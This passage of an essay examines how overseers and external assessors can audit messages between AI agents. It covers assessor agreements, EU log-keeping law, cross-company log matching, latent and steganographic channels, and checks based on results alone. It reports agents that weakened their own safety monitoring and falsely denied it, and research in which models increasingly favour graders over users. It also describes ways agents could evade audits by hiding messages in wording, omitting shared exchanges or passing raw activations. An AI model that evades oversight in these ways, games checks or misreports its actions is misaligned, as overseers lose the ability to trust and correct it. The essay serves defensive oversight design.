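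By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although the terms let it veto the whole review. The three METR researchers had based their review entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. The most likely explanation for the difference is that assessors with deeper access see more that a company wants to keep secret. A right to publish is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence the public will get.

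In November, OpenAI agreed terms for an assessment pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce, one of the assessors, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

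Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. They can read the unedited reasoning of a few models and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

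The other three have different tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, including when OpenAI uses them internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the published terms for the other two. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can sample that run's records. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

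Apollo Research also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also lets the company decide whether some of the evidence can be used, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that outsiders could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that agents have been hiding messages.

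It is doubtful how far any of this covers messages between agents. OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive includes model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, but doesn't mention such messages, and neither do Transluce's terms. Assessors would still see some of them in practice. If several agents took part in a training run, METR's sample of the run's records might well include what they wrote to each other. If OpenAI's staff use teams of agents, Apollo could hardly investigate internal use without looking at those teams. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to read whatever logs an employee can, but Anthropic redacts the kind of confidential work that agents discuss when they write code for a developer.

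An agreement written with cross-links in mind would let the assessor draw a random sample from the complete log and require the company to list every channel it does not log. The sampling arithmetic holds only if the sample is random. If the company picks the messages, a sample of 5 per cent could easily contain none of the bad ones.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. That applies even more to cross-links, because an assessor could test every agent separately and find nothing wrong. But all these agreements concern the companies that develop the models. If a retailer buys access to a model and sets thirteen agents to work on its customer records, none of these assessors has a right to see the retailer's logs.

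### The law on keeping logs

A public authority might have the right to audit the cross-links. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them to record events automatically. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Both the maker and the company using the system must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, and an authority can demand access to them if it gives its reasons.

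The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Companies therefore have to check which date applies to their system.

The logging duty refers to events in general and doesn't mention messages between agents or message identifiers. A company whose agents rank job applicants could perhaps comply by recording each application and the final ranking, without keeping anything the agents told each other. An auditor would then know the ranking but not how the agents reached it. The team that moves customer records is probably not a high-risk system unless it forms part of one.

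Six months may also be too short, since a faulty migration can go unnoticed for longer. But keeping all messages for years could break European law, because they may contain customers' personal data, which companies aren't allowed to store for longer than necessary. One compromise is to delete the text of old messages but keep their identifiers, senders, recipients and times. An auditor could still see who contacted whom and what route a message took, but couldn't read it.

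### Links between companies

The retailer in this example controls every agent in its team, so it can log all of them. When its agents deal with a supplier's agents, it controls only one end of the link. Reid and colleagues point out in their 2026 framework that on the open internet there may be no common authority, and that controls increasingly depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

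Suppose the supplier's agent sends the retailer's agent a message about a late delivery. The supplier records sending it and the retailer records receiving it. If both records use the same identifier, the companies can compare lists. An identifier that appears only on the supplier's list means the message got lost or somebody deleted the retailer's record. The companies can compare fingerprints of the messages without revealing the text.

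Comparing two agents' logs won't reveal a message that both have left out. If the agents secretly agreed to overlook a late delivery, they could both omit that exchange and their logs would still match. The platform that carries their messages could keep a third copy that the agents couldn't alter, but it would miss anything they sent another way.

The more companies a false claim passes through, the more of them must share records for an auditor to trace it. If it passes through four companies, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of having usable records and agreeing to share them, the auditor can get the complete route only about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). The company whose agent introduced the false claim also has the most reason to refuse.

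Cross-links are harder to audit on the open internet. Ruan describes Moltbook, a social network with more than 770,000 registered AI agents, of which about 90,700 were active during the study period. The active agents alone could form about 4.1 billion pairs. People run the agents on their own computers or cloud accounts, with no central orchestrator to keep a log. Ruan argues that existing rules, including the AI Act, broadly suit teams inside one company but can't govern an open society of agents, partly because some of those rules rely on a single jurisdiction or a fixed person in charge.

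An auditor may not know whose agent sent a message. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill. A data breach at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million of the tokens that agents use to prove who they are. Anyone who obtained a working token could have posted as the agent it belonged to, and a log would have recorded the wrong sender.

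### Messages that nobody can read

This assumes that agents write to each other in words. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, calculates with them, and turns the result back into text. Two agents with compatible models could skip the last step and pass the numbers directly. An auditor could still log the link and the route, but the message would be thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning.

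Such a channel could also carry far more information than text. If a model chooses each piece of a word from a list of 100,000, each choice carries at most about 17 bits. An internal state of 4,096 numbers, each 16 bits long, takes up 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as many. Much of that may be redundant, but an auditor has no simple way to tell which part matters.

Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text might help auditors. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had found such translation tractable but a complete account of a model's mechanisms difficult. Translation tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools were designed to look inside a single model, so a developer would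 have to test them separately on messages between two models.

One possible test is to translate the internal state that A1 sent and give B2 the translation instead. If B2 then behaves differently, the translation left out something important. If not, it probably captured whatever mattered for that task, though the original might have contained something that would matter later. Until developers have good results from tests like this, a team that needs auditing should communicate in words, even if that is slower.

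Agents can also coordinate through messages hidden in ordinary text, as Reid and colleagues mention. If A1 can phrase a routine status report in sixteen equally natural ways, its choice of wording can carry four bits, enough to identify one of nine workers. A program that rewords every message before delivery would remove most of this hidden information, but it would also sometimes garble a message, which is the problem that cross-links are supposed to solve.

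### Asking the agents

Asking an agent what it did is much easier than decoding its messages, but the answer may be false. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation for it.

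An agent that makes a false denial may have lost track of its earlier actions rather than intended to deceive, but the effect on an auditor is much the same. Suppose one agent in a hundred has tampered with its monitoring, half of those deny it when asked, and innocent agents always deny it. A denial then lowers the chance that an agent is guilty only from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A confession proves guilt in this example, although real agents may also confess to things they haven't done.

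An auditor should ask the agents, preferably separately, and use their answers to decide which records to read. If A1 reports that it told B2 about the dates on Tuesday, the auditor can quickly confirm this in the log. If the log was switched off on Tuesday, the auditor has found a problem regardless of A1's answer.

### Judging by results alone

Perhaps the overseer could ignore the messages and check only the finished work, as in Beer's algedonic loop. The overseer of a hundred agents would then inspect one result instead of 49,500 messages, and it wouldn't matter whether the agents communicated in English or in lists of numbers.

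How well an audit works depends on what it checks. Suppose the old records give the day before the month, but B2's program reads the month first unless that produces an impossible date. It reads 25/04 correctly but turns 03/04, the third of April, into the fourth of March. If the dates are spread evenly over the year, the program gets 132 of every 365 wrong, or 36 per cent. An auditor who checked only that the number of records was right and every date was valid would find no fault. One who compared ten random records with a reliable source would find at least one wrong date about 99 per cent of the time.

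A team could write such a program by accident. The greater worry is that training teaches agents to satisfy the check instead of doing the work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which it followed. Later versions sided more often with the grader. Apollo Research, which did the work with OpenAI, says it shows that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences as reinforcement learning progresses.

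This is a serious problem for an overseer who relies on results alone, because that overseer is in the grader's position. A team that knows the overseer counts records and looks for impossible dates may produce the right number of records and no impossible dates, even if the customers' birthdays are wrong. But the experiment can't show how often a released model would behave this way in ordinary work, because the researchers put the conflicting beliefs into the models and all the versions came from one training run.

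The danger is greatest when the developer uses the overseer's verdicts as training rewards. An overseer can reduce this danger by keeping some checks out of training and changing them from one job to the next, so that doing the work properly is the easiest way to pass. If the team passes the checks it knew about but fails the others, the overseer has good reason to open the logs, starting with the messages about how the work would be checked.
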